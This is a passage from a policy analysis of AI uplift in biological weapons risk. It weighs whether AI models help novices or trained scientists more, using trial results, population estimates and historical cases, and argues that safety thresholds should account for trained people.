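Only the conclusions about laboratory work could easily change, because newer models may be better, not because of how the evidence was weighted. These conclusions should therefore always include the generation of models they cover.

Doubling the laboratory effect wouldn't necessarily double the risk of a disaster. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that even a fivefold effect would make a disaster only a little more than twice as likely.

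### Novices or trained people

None of these tests changes the table entries for trained people in the laboratory, because those entries are empty. Yet these entries may matter most, because someone who can already grow cells and run a protocol has overcome the obstacles that stopped most of Active Site's novices, so good advice is more likely to lead to a finished result.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can also get more out of a model. In their data, participants with more biology experience did not clearly gain more from AI (p = 0.27). But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on the 30-point experience scale, so this comparison included few trained people.

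The best argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Righetti's model of bioterrorism risk includes 150,000 people with laboratory biology PhDs and 220 million without one. If one in a million people in each group wanted to cause mass death, that would be 220 people without the PhD and, on average, 0.15 with it. Another reason is that many experts could already do the work without AI.

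On Righetti's estimates, a hypothetical future AI coach would enable another 30,000 PhDs to make a virus. It would enable as many people in the rest of the population if it worked for just one in 7,300. No trial with 77 people per group could detect an effect that small. A null result among novices therefore can't show that experts are the greater concern, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

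Those who worry more about experts reply that wanting to cause harm isn't enough, and that past attackers with serious biological ambitions often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists for its weapons programmes, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum's biological attacks still failed, which suggests that a capable model might most help people who have some training, money and intent but lack a few specific skills.

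Trained people could also do more damage than untrained people, because they are better placed to use AI agents and design tools together and might attempt something worse than a known biological agent. Anthropic has similarly warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. By the time AI can guide a complete beginner through the work, it will probably have been helping people with some training for a while. Those people may therefore account for most of the added risk at first, and novices for most of it later, if AI ever gets enough of them through every stage. Safety thresholds based only on novices would then be reached after the risk had already risen.

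Science and engineering graduates fall between the two groups and account for slightly more than half of the extra capable people in Righetti's estimates. Some have years of laboratory experience, while others, such as most engineers, have no more than Active Site's novices. Repeating Active Site's trial with an added group of biology graduates, half of them using AI, would begin to fill one of the empty cells. If models helped the graduates but did little for the novices, developers would have good reason to set their thresholds by what trained people can do.
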